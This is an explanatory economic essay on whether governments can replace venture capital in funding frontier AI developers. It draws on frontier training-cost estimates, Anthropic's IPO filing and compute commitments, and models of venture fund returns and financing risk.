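# Whether governments can replace venture capital in paying for frontier AI

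## The question and the kinds of money involved

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains such models. Young technology companies often raise their first large sums from venture capital (VC) funds, which pool investors' money, buy shares in young private companies and sell those shares some years later. Frontier models now cost more than these funds normally handle, and governments have begun to support developers by buying shares, lending, cutting taxes, signing purchase contracts and providing computing power. Whether this public support can replace venture capital depends a good deal on what "replace" means.

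To train a model, a developer runs a very large amount of text, images and other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers (billions or more) until its output improves. Training uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the chips need data centres and a great deal of electricity. All this capacity is usually called compute. The developer also pays for researchers, engineers and many experiments that never become a product. It has no customers for the model until the model is finished.

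Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a planned public share sale gives an idea of the lag. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company linked a rise in its revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company owes billions for compute, while its customers can leave at any time. Who bears that risk depends on the form of the funding.

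### Equity, debt, grants, tax relief and compute

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on chips and a training run, no one buys the model, and the developer resells the chips for $30 million. The developer loses $70 million.

Equity is money paid for a share in the ownership of a company. Shareholders cannot ask for the money back. They gain if the company's value rises and bear losses before anyone else, so if they had put up the whole $100 million, they would lose the missing $70 million. The US government became a shareholder in August 2025, when the chip maker Intel sold it a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion, so taxpayers gain or lose as the value of that stake changes. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the stake's value rose to as much as $61 billion and then fell to roughly $41 billion.

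Debt is money that the borrower must repay, usually with interest, whether or not the project works. A failed company repays its lenders before its shareholders get anything, so lenders lose only what its assets cannot cover. If a bank had lent $40 million of the $100 million, it would collect the $30 million from the chips and lose $10 million, while the shareholders would lose their entire $60 million. A loan guarantee, a government promise to repay the lender if the borrower does not, would shift the bank's $10 million loss to taxpayers.

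A grant is money that a government gives for a stated purpose without asking for repayment or shares. Taxpayers lose the grant money if the project fails and have no direct claim on the profit if it succeeds.

Tax relief lowers the tax bill of a company that spends money in a way the government wants to encourage. The company has to find the money first, so its owners and lenders bear most of the loss, and the treasury bears the tax it has given up. With a 20% tax credit, which the company subtracts from its tax bill, the treasury would bear $20 million of the $100 million. A company without profits may owe no tax to subtract the credit from, which is a problem for a business that spends long before it earns.

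Payment in kind means that the funder provides compute itself rather than money to buy it. The provider then can't use the same machines to serve somebody else. Even in a government programme, the provider can be a private organisation. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) describes the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US scheme that gives researchers computing power, data and tools. Companies and other private bodies donated most of the pilot's resources, including compute from Amazon's cloud business and access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

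Deals often mix these forms. Many of the US government's recent share purchases come with loans and supply agreements, as Mint reports, and some involve warrants, which are rights to buy shares later. The taxpayer can therefore be owner, lender and customer of the same company, so one failure damages all three positions.

### Industrial policy

Industrial policy is government action meant to change which industries or technologies a country develops. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, applies the term to the investment, regulation and spending that governments use to try to shape, and at present mostly promote, national strength in AI. The institute includes direct investment, subsidies, tax credits, public computing facilities and government data that companies may use. It also includes competition policy, because a decision to allow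 or block a merger can determine who owns a technology. Influential figures in British technology, for example, still complain that the UK gave away a national champion by letting Google buy the AI laboratory DeepMind.

Some of these instruments don't require a large payment. In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration plans to designate more than two dozen AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as "national champions" and help them expand abroad. CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'* repeated the report but noted that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

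Much industrial policy supports private investors rather than trying to replace them. The AI Now Institute uses the term "de-risking" for arrangements in which the state creates a lucrative market for private firms and bears most of the real risk itself. One of its examples is the Small Business Innovation Research programme, a long-running US scheme that funds research in small companies and whose design reduced venture capitalists' risk. Public money of this kind makes venture investing more attractive, an effect economists call crowding in.

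Who does the work also matters once the state has paid. Sitaraman and Parek distinguish four arrangements. In outsourced provision, a government contracts with private suppliers. In networked collaboration, it finances universities and non-profit institutes, as New York State does with its Empire AI computing centre, where scientists at the partner universities guide the technical decisions. In state-corporate fusion, it acts through investment funds and state-owned companies; China is their main example. A public option is a service that the government builds and runs itself, alongside private ones. Sitaraman and Parek judge outsourcing the quickest because the private capacity already exists, but warn that it can entrench the few firms that dominate the market and leave the government dependent on them. Networked collaboration avoids some of that dependence, but it would need enormous scale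 and long-term political support to compete with private companies for talent and resources.

### Three meanings of "substitute"

In the strongest sense, a government replaces venture capital when it pays the full cost of a frontier model and private investors are no longer needed. In a weaker sense, it pays only for the research, companies or regions that private investors have passed over. A government can also replace venture capitalists in a particular job. They supply money, choose companies, release money in stages, oversee management and sell their stakes so that the money can be reinvested. A government might do some of these jobs well and others badly.

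The US government's share portfolio is far too small to fund frontier AI on its own. Mint counts 43 deals since the start of President Trump's second term, in chips, minerals, quantum computing and other fields, and the Council on Foreign Relations puts their total value at around $30 billion. Anthropic recently raised $65 billion in a single funding round, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), so the entire portfolio would have covered less than half of that round.

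One of the deals puts $150 million into xLight, which makes lasers for chip production. A sum that large can determine whether a young company survives, but it fills a funding gap only if private investors would not have paid anyway, and we can't tell that from the size of the investment.

The government has clearly done one of venture capital's jobs, supplying money, and it has made a large paper profit on Intel. But a portfolio also needs someone to track it, rebalance it and sell holdings. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations complains of "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer".

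A large state might still be able to pay the whole cost if it chose to. China is putting $138 billion into a state-backed venture fund, which Eesley's *Why leading on AI innovation means thinking beyond 'market freedom'* contrasts with American cuts to science funding. That is about as much as Anthropic has raised in total, although the Chinese fund has to pay for many technologies. Public and private money are also sometimes combined. MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi, took part in Anthropic's $65 billion round alongside private investors.

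### Where the question came from

The question took its present shape in April 2024, from two lines of thought that are easy to confuse. One appears in John Letzing's article for the World Economic Forum, *To fully appreciate AI expectations, look to the trillions being invested* (2024). Letzing noted that governments were joining in the financing of AI, which he called industrial policy. He listed a reported $40 billion Saudi initiative, $30 billion in American subsidies for makers of AI chips, a €540 million supercomputer financed by the EU, France and the Netherlands, and a $1.2 billion Indian "AI mission".

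Letzing's case for public money was that countries without venture investors and start-ups of their own can use industrial policy to compete on more equal terms. He did not claim that AI had become too expensive for venture capital. He described venture investors as spending lavishly, and wrote that they had recently valued eight prominent start-ups at an average of 83 times their projected annual revenue. He also reported a disagreement between two economists at that year's Davos meeting. Laura D'Andrea Tyson defended industrial policy, arguing that markets ignore national security, while Adam Posen would say only that such policy had sometimes coincided with success and sometimes not.

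*The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) collected cost forecasts from people who study or build frontier models. One cloud company estimated that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost over $4.6 million to train. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4, released in 2023, cost "more than" $100 million. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected models costing over $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion by 2025.

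Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, explained that the computing power used to train the most capable models was growing about fourfold a year while efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3, so the cost roughly tripled every year. At that rate, a cost of $100 million in 2023 would reach about $219 billion in 2030. Epoch's own median projection for that year, which covered hardware but not salaries, was $140 billion, and Sevilla called it "a naive extrapolation". If that figure tripled every year for five more years, it would reach $34 trillion in 2035, more than the United States now produces in a year. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had warned that on the existing trend, the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than the whole US economy produces by around the mid-2030s. He expected the trend to hit a limit first, since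 nobody would spend even 1% of national output on a training run unless the resulting model were very good.

Two and a half years later, the leading developers have not reached the limit, partly because costs have grown more slowly than the boldest forecast predicted. Anthropic spent $2.3 billion on compute for all purposes in the first half of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so Amodei's forecast of a $10 billion model seems to have been premature for his own company. Investors have also kept investing. By Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. It has also taken on compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash, and must raise the difference from future customers or investors. But Anthropic is unusually successful at fundraising, so we can infer little from its accounts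 about what a developer in a country with few venture investors can raise.

### The main positions

Some writers argue that states must step in. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, cites the Tennessee Valley Authority as a precedent for public management of computing capacity, electricity and data. The US government used this public corporation to take charge of power generation in a poor region in the 1930s. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, reports a proposal by the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett to nationalise parts of the AI industry, but argues that the state would do better as a referee. Kim's argument is about private power and who shares in the gains, so it would hold even if private investors were willing to cover all the costs.

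Others think private capital is enough. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief had mentioned a possible government backstop. Newsio's *Trump AI czar Sacks says 'no federal bailout for AI'* (2025) quotes him as writing that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that "If one fails, others will take its place." That is a sound reason not to rescue a single company, but a weaker one if demand for AI falls generally, which would hit all five at the same time. Semafor's *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who argues that public backstops look like the natural endpoint if officials believe that winning an AI race against China is existential. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial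 Intelligence* (2026), opposes state control and ownership more broadly and thinks demands for them return with every major technology.

The remaining position is that states should fund only what markets neglect. The classic source is the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued in 1962 that private firms invest too little in basic research because much of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it. Sitaraman and Parek report the same reasoning among advocates of public AI, who name energy management and education as fields that profit-seeking companies might underserve. Scholars have long disagreed about how well governments choose such projects, with Josh Lerner stressing the failures and Mariana Mazzucato the successes. Eesley draws on both to argue that public investment builds on itself where strong institutions, such as university licensing offices and applied-research institutes,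 carry research into business, and dissipates where they are missing. He criticizes the usual debate over state funding and market freedom for leaving out these institutions. For AI, he lists access to compute, evaluation, safety research and the auditing of frontier models as work that still lacks settled institutions of this kind. A government could fund all of this work without financing any frontier developer.

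## What a frontier developer spends money on

Published figures for the cost of frontier AI range from under $6 million to over $900 billion. Most are defensible, but they measure different things, so a government that offers to pay for a model needs to know which costs it would cover.

The final training run is the one long computation that produces the model a developer releases. Research compute includes that run, small trial models, failed runs, unreleased models, and the developer's own use of AI in its research. Serving customers also costs money, and this cost grows with the number of users because every answer uses chips and electricity. Typically a cloud company builds the data centres where all this work takes place, buys the chips, and recovers the money by charging the developer rent for years. Adding that rent to the cost of building and equipping the data centres therefore counts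 the same machines twice.

Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and $2 billion on serving users. The final training runs of the models it released accounted for only a minority of the research spending, so a grant that covered one final run would have left most of the research cost to other funders.

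### Pricing a training run

The quickest way to estimate the compute cost of a training run is to multiply chip-hours by the hourly cost of a chip. Chip-hours are the total number of calculations in the run divided by the number one chip completes in an hour. A chip's actual hourly output is well below its advertised maximum because chips spend time waiting for data from one another.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training its model cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. On the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used, the work would have taken about 57 days. DeepSeek said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, but it still became famous as the price of competing with American developers. It is closer to what someone who already had the method, the staff and access to the chips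 would pay to repeat the run.

A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, so the other common method is amortisation, which spreads the purchase price over the chips' useful life and charges the training run for the part it uses. If a $400 million cluster lasts four years and training takes three months, the run uses a sixteenth of the cluster's life, or $25 million. Electricity is added to this, and a fuller estimate also includes the pay of the researchers and engineers.

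*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues, 2024) applies both methods to past models. It estimates that the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million, while the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. The chips went on to do other work, so only a small part of their price should be charged to the run, but somebody still had to pay the full price first.

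The amortised cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a pace that would take it past $1 billion by 2027. For the four models whose costs the researchers broke down, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, staff accounted for 29–49% of the development cost and energy for only 2–6%. Sam Altman put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million, a figure that probably covers more than hardware and power.

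Epoch AI later estimated about $490 million for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. That is somewhat above the trend from GPT-4. All these estimates come from outsiders and have wide margins of error, because developers seldom publish the numbers needed to check them.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus reports the company's total spending on compute but not the cost of any single training run, because the company manages its compute as one pool for all purposes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% of the compute money, about $2.38 billion, went on serving paying customers. Free access to Claude took up to $640 million more, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

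Serving customers is therefore a good business. After paying for the compute used to serve them, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Marketing and commissions to the cloud companies that resell Claude reduced that to 66 cents. Research cost slightly more than what remained, which left an operating loss of $693 million.

Revenue plus that loss gives total operating costs of about $17 billion, so compute made up slightly more than half. If a government had supplied all of Anthropic's compute for free, the company would still have had about $8 billion of other costs in six months. A public laboratory would still have to pay salaries, but it would avoid some of the other costs, such as commissions to resellers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts sales, marketing and partnership costs at $3.2 billion for the half-year.

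Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.96 billion in the third quarter, but it made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations.

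Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's compute costs for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Nearly $10 billion of that came in the third quarter, more than in the entire first half. Anthropic made about $1.70 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, down from $2.08 in the previous quarter. It had underestimated how much capacity it would need, and companies that buy capacity late pay more for it.

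### Why most of the investors' money is still there

Anthropic still holds nearly all the money it has raised, mainly because its customers now pay most of its bills. Mowshowitz notes that its business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026. Investors' money had to cover the shortfall in earlier years, when both the shortfall and the company were much smaller. Compute for 2025 cost $7.3 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*.

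Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments rather than from spending. A convertible note is a loan that the investor can swap for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the shares it may have to issue become more valuable, and under accounting rules Anthropic must record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

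Anthropic pays for most of its compute as suppliers deliver it, but investors provide the money years earlier. The $65 billion round, nearly half of everything it had raised, closed in May 2026. The cash is better thought of as a reserve for contracts under which suppliers have barely begun to bill. That reserve was already large before the November share sale and private placement, which The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts at $107.3 billion.

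### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

In the autumn of 2026, different reports put Anthropic's compute commitments at $518 billion, $567 billion, about $800 billion and over $900 billion. To help explain the differences, the table lists the terms of each deal in the October filing, as Tom's Hardware compiled them. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
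|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of TPUs) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some from 2026 | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity that never arrives |
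| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly: $34.9 billion depends on Lambda leasing a site in time |
| AMD | Probably over $20 billion | From 2027 | Only after a serious breach by AMD |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated |

The $518 billion comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. According to the Reuters report, which CNA ran as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, the draft named six partners, and about 80% of the spending either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom accounted for $413.7 billion, almost exactly that 80%. The rest was up to $84.5 billion for xAI (SpaceXAI in the table) and about $20 billion for AMD. The total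 left out Nscale and Lambda, and the sums for SpaceXAI and Microsoft were higher in the October filing.

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion of agreements to the estimate in the table's last row. She describes the $417 billion as a deal signed on 31 December 2025. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, describes it as what Anthropic has committed since the end of 2025. This is much more plausible, because Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started came to only a little over $100 billion at the end of that year. If so, the $567 billion omits the older commitments.

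The rows of the table add up to between $782 billion and $807 billion, but this sum mixes minimum payments with upper limits and estimates. MarketWatch also arrived at $807 billion, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* rightly warns against reading that number as a fixed liability.

Anthropic left its own total blank in October, reported $895.4 billion on 2 November, and raised that to $900.9 billion eight days later. The total covers purchase agreements and leases through 2045, including leases that have not started. It excludes the last two rows of the table because those deals set no fixed dollar amount, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* explains. Anthropic expects such deals to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, which would bring the total to about $1.05 trillion to $1.08 trillion.

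The first seven rows of the table add up to $637 billion, about $264 billion less than Anthropic's own total. Google's contract has since grown by about $7 billion. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from agreements that the filing mentions but doesn't describe.

Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the November total is for arrangements that include a right to terminate or that start only if certain conditions are met. That leaves about $682 billion, or 76% of the total, close to the share in the September draft. Some of this remainder also depends on use. Nscale, for example, bills only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.

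The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which now come to at least $276 billion, have the strictest terms. According to Mint's *Explained*, if Anthropic spends less than the $110 billion minimum in its Amazon contract, it must pay the difference. If it used only $90 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would still owe the other $20 billion. Terms like these would make a voluntary pause in development expensive.

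### When the money falls due

Spreading the commitments over time makes their total only slightly less alarming. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion, so at that rate the next year's commitments would consume all its revenue and leave nothing for staff. The company needs to keep growing quickly or draw on its reserve.

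Its customers have promised it much less. Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and that it has been offering discounts to business customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. In a podcast early in 2026, Amodei said that if he misjudged the growth rate by a single year, "then you go bankrupt". He has also said that Anthropic plans its purchases around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considers possible, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. That forecast depends on Anthropic judging the range of outcomes well, and it has little history to go on, since its revenue in all of 2023 was $41 million.

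Suppliers may eventually accept less than their contracts specify. Cloud contracts usually last five years or less, and Corey Quinn, an economist at a company that helps businesses manage cloud bills, expects Anthropic's ten-year agreement with Amazon to change long before it expires. Mint's *Anthropic IPO* quotes him as saying that anything beyond three or four years is "throwing darts in the dark". A renegotiation would save Anthropic from ruin by shifting the loss to whoever built the data centres.

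The payments due in a single year are the more useful comparison for a government. One developer's payments of $70.7 billion would use up about half of China's state-backed venture fund.

### OpenAI and the cloud companies

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its plans are harder to check. The best-known is Stargate, a $500 billion programme of data centres whose costs OpenAI expects to share with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and MGX of Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported that by February 2026 the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, and the first may well include capacity that OpenAI never orders. Neither is comparable with Anthropic's $900.9 billion, which counts existing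 agreements.

Most of the construction money comes from larger companies. According to the Financial Times, after their first-quarter results Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Capital spending is money for lasting assets, here mostly data centres and the equipment inside them. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion, twice what Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon over ten years. Only part of the $725 billion supports independent frontier developers, because the cloud companies also build for their own AI models and for many thousands of other customers, and Meta builds largely for itself.

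The distinction between renting and building data centres is becoming less clear. Forlini describes Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the buildings while Anthropic leases the compute directly. The company expects this to be cheaper in the long run and to reduce its dependence on cloud companies that sell competing models. It also exposes Anthropic more directly to costs that are normally bundled into a cloud bill. The company has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) mentions a reported $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, which Reuters could not verify.

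### Falling costs and the frontier

All this spending has grown while AI of any given quality has become much cheaper. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, as researchers developed better designs and training methods. Prices for users have fallen too. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that the price of matching an earlier model's score on a test had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test.

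Anthropic's releases follow the pattern. The company says a task costs about 40% less with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, than with Opus 5, because the newer model has a lower price and is more efficient.

A rough calculation shows how the cost of reproducing a given model can fall while the cost of a frontier run rises. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Jaime Sevilla's figure for efficiency gains, a factor of 1.3 a year, raises this to about 3.7 if it reflects cheaper hardware alone. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2 million to reproduce three years later. Over the same three years, the price of a frontier run would rise to about $1.4 billion if it followed the 2.4-fold annual trend that Cottier and colleagues measured. These numbers are not a forecast, but the gap is so wide that moderate errors in the rates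 would not close it.

More efficient training has not reduced spending at the frontier because developers put the savings into better models. A team that learns to train twice as efficiently can build the same model for half the money or a better model for the same money. Competition favours the better model, since customers can switch and the price of last year's capability is falling fast. EconoTimes reports that lower prices on new models, together with contractual discounts, took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. A developer that stopped training would immediately save most of its research bill, but the income that pays for its compute contracts would then shrink.

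When answers get cheaper, people also tend to ask for more of them, so total spending on serving can rise while each task costs less. In one year, Anthropic's serving bill grew 2.3-fold while its revenue grew 14-fold.

What a state can afford depends heavily on whether it needs the newest models. If it wants a capable model for schools or hospitals and can accept one that is a year or two behind, the price falls every year. Matching the newest models means continuing to pay a price that rises.

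Following other developers is cheaper, but it depends partly on their spending. Followers learn which methods work from those who tried them first, and some train their models on better models' answers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* suggests that these probably include other AI laboratories training on its models' answers.

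## How venture capital works and where frontier AI strains it

Venture capitalists mostly invest other people's money. Their limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, promise a sum to a fund, and the fund's managers draw on it as they find companies worth backing. *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O’Sullivan, 2016) describes a typical fund as lasting about ten years. Over the first five, the managers buy stakes in ten to twenty young companies. Over the next five, they try to turn those stakes into cash through exits, in which another company buys the start-up or the start-up sells shares to the public. The limited partners get their capital back first, and the managers typically keep 20% of the rest.

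Venture capital firms invest in rounds. A seed round is usually $1 million or less, the next rounds (Series A, Series B and so on) are around $10 million each, and late rounds can exceed $100 million. These sums have risen since 2016. Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026) puts the median American Series A round this year at $17.4 million.

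Most of the companies fail, so the fund has to earn its return from the few that don't. Suppose a $100 million fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies. Six return nothing, three return $15 million each, and one returns $300 million, for a total of $345 million. The managers keep $49 million, a fifth of the profit, and the limited partners receive $296 million, almost three times what they put in (annual fees would lower this a little). Without the $300 million company, the limited partners would have got back $45 million.

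Brown and Singh (2024), in *Why Venture Capital Is Indispensable for U.S. Industrial Strategy*, explain that a winner of this kind "returns the fund", meaning it repays the whole fund by itself. (Brown is a partner in a venture firm.) They give the example of Peter Thiel's $500,000 investment in Facebook, which brought him $1.1 billion, 2,200 times his money. A company that will probably double in value is of little use to such a fund, because doubling $10 million doesn't make up for six failures.

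### The five jobs

A government that wants to replace venture capital has to supply money, select companies, release the money in stages, oversee management and sell its stakes, or find somebody else to do these jobs.

Venture capital's most visible job is supplying money to start-ups, which often have nothing a bank could seize if they failed to repay a loan. Gaddy and colleagues also point to what investors call the valley of death, where a technology is too advanced for public research money but not yet ready to sell.

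According to Brown and Singh, venture capitalists choose companies by the founding team, the size of the market and the maturity of the technology. The market must be large enough for several competitors to grow and still repay their investors ten times over. The technology must be past basic research, so that customers can try a product within a few years. Even good venture capitalists can be wrong about most of the companies they choose. In the example, six of the managers' ten picks failed, yet they nearly tripled their investors' money. A public body with the same record might find it hard to defend each failure individually.

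Staging means paying for a test before paying for the whole project. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) gives the example of a biotechnology company that tries a compound on mice. Depending on the results, investors may fund primate trials, fund more work on mice, or stop. The right to stop can be worth more than the project itself. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 20% chance of earning $400 million. Investors who commit everything at the start lose $20 million on average. If the first $10 million buys a test that reveals whether the project will work, they spend the other $90 million only if it will, and gain $52 million on average.

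Venture investors usually oversee a company through its board. An early investor often takes a board seat and can question spending or help replace the chief executive. In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (2020), Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda worried that venture firms had recently become less strict about oversight.

Selling the stake returns the money to the limited partners and gives them an objective measure of how well the managers chose. Brown and Singh note that venture firms rely on the same institutions to back one fund after another. A firm with poor returns therefore struggles to raise its next fund, and others choose companies instead.

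Venture capital works best for companies that are cheap to test, quick to grow and easy to sell. Lerner and Nanda argued that only a very narrow band of innovations meets these requirements. Brown and Singh report that 83% of American venture investment between 1995 and 2019 went to life sciences and information technology, the latter mostly software. Software start-ups became particularly cheap once they could rent computers from a cloud company instead of buying them. Brown and Singh counted AI as pure software and expected it to have no trouble attracting venture money. They were right about the money, but frontier developers need capital on the scale of heavy industry, even though they sell software.

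### Is frontier AI too big for a venture fund?

People who think frontier AI has outgrown venture capital say that the cheques are too large, the bets too concentrated, the entry price too high, the wait for returns too long and the next funding round too uncertain. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that a venture fund's contract with its limited partners often caps the share it may put into one company. If the cap were 10%, an exceptionally large $10 billion fund could invest at most $1 billion in one company. Anthropic's $65 billion round would need 65 such funds, with $650 billion between them. By comparison, Brown and Singh put all American venture investment in the boom year of 2021 at $354 billion.

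Venture firms can get round the cap by setting up a separate vehicle to buy shares in a single company and letting limited partners choose whether to join. This allows a larger investment in the company, but the vehicle has no other holdings whose gains could offset a loss.

Spreading money over ten AI companies also protects a fund less than it seems to, because the companies depend on the same demand, often on the same chips, and in many cases on one another. If a pension fund invests through five venture firms, all five may hold shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. The pension fund's risk is then concentrated even though each venture fund has kept to its cap on investment in any one company.

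The entry price limits what a late investor can earn. An investor who buys in at a $1 trillion valuation needs the company to reach about $3 trillion to triple their money. If the company then issues new shares that make up a fifth of the total, the investor's stake shrinks by a fifth, and the company has to reach $3.75 trillion. For a $1 billion stake to earn back an entire $10 billion fund, the company would have to be worth $10 trillion, even without dilution. By comparison, National Law Review's *Q3 2026* cites a combined valuation of $5.7 trillion for 992 unicorns, which are private companies worth at least $1 billion each.

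Late investors can fairly reply that they take a different kind of risk. A company with billions in revenue is less likely to become worthless than a start-up with a prototype, so the return doesn't have to cover the losses from six failures. Tripling in five years is a return of about 25% a year, which most investors would be very happy with. But this kind of investment no longer needs a venture capitalist, because any large investor that can read a company's accounts could make it.

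The complaint that venture funds end too soon is the weakest. Anthropic started in 2021 and went public in 2026, well within the ten-year life of a typical fund. Lock-up agreements can still delay early shareholders, often stopping them from selling for the first 180 days after a listing, as Gaddy and colleagues point out. Fund life is a bigger problem for a developer whose research takes longer to produce a product. Hardly any company could afford to buy a developer valued at $1 trillion, so an exit depends almost entirely on the stock market.

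### When the next round fails

A company that needs several rounds of funding depends on investors who haven't yet agreed to fund it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf define financing risk as the risk that these later investors will refuse even though the company's prospects have not changed.

In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, a company needs the same sum in every round until it fails or finds a buyer. Investors can see whether the market is good or bad, and buyers pay less in a bad market because the company can't raise money elsewhere. If the values in their charts are read as millions of dollars, the company needs $100 million a round. Each round brings a 50% chance of a sale, a 20% chance of failure and a 30% chance that the company needs another $100 million. A buyer pays $300 million in a good market and $100 million in a bad one. The market has an 80% chance of staying in the same state from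 one round to the next, and investors want a return of 10%.

In a good market the expected sale price is $260 million. A 50% chance of a sale is therefore worth $130 million, or $118 million after allowing for the 10% return. The chance of going on to another round adds about $5 million, so the investment is worth $23 million more than it costs. In a bad market the expected price drops to $140 million, and the same calculation gives a loss of $35 million. Investors would fund this company in the good market and refuse it in the bad one, although its technology is just as likely to work.

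Perhaps the most surprising result in the paper is that a richer investor does not solve the problem. Suppose an investor has enough money for two rounds. If the market is bad when the second round comes, she has one round's money left and faces the same losing bet as everybody else, so she doesn't invest. She knows this from the start, so the extra money doesn't make the first round any more attractive. The same reasoning applies to three rounds or ten. Without a binding promise, the only safe backer is one with enough capital to pay for every future round from the returns on that capital. At a 10% return, a company that needs $5 million a year needs a backer willing to set aside $50 million. A new AI laboratory that needed $5 billion a year would need a backer willing to set aside $50 billion.

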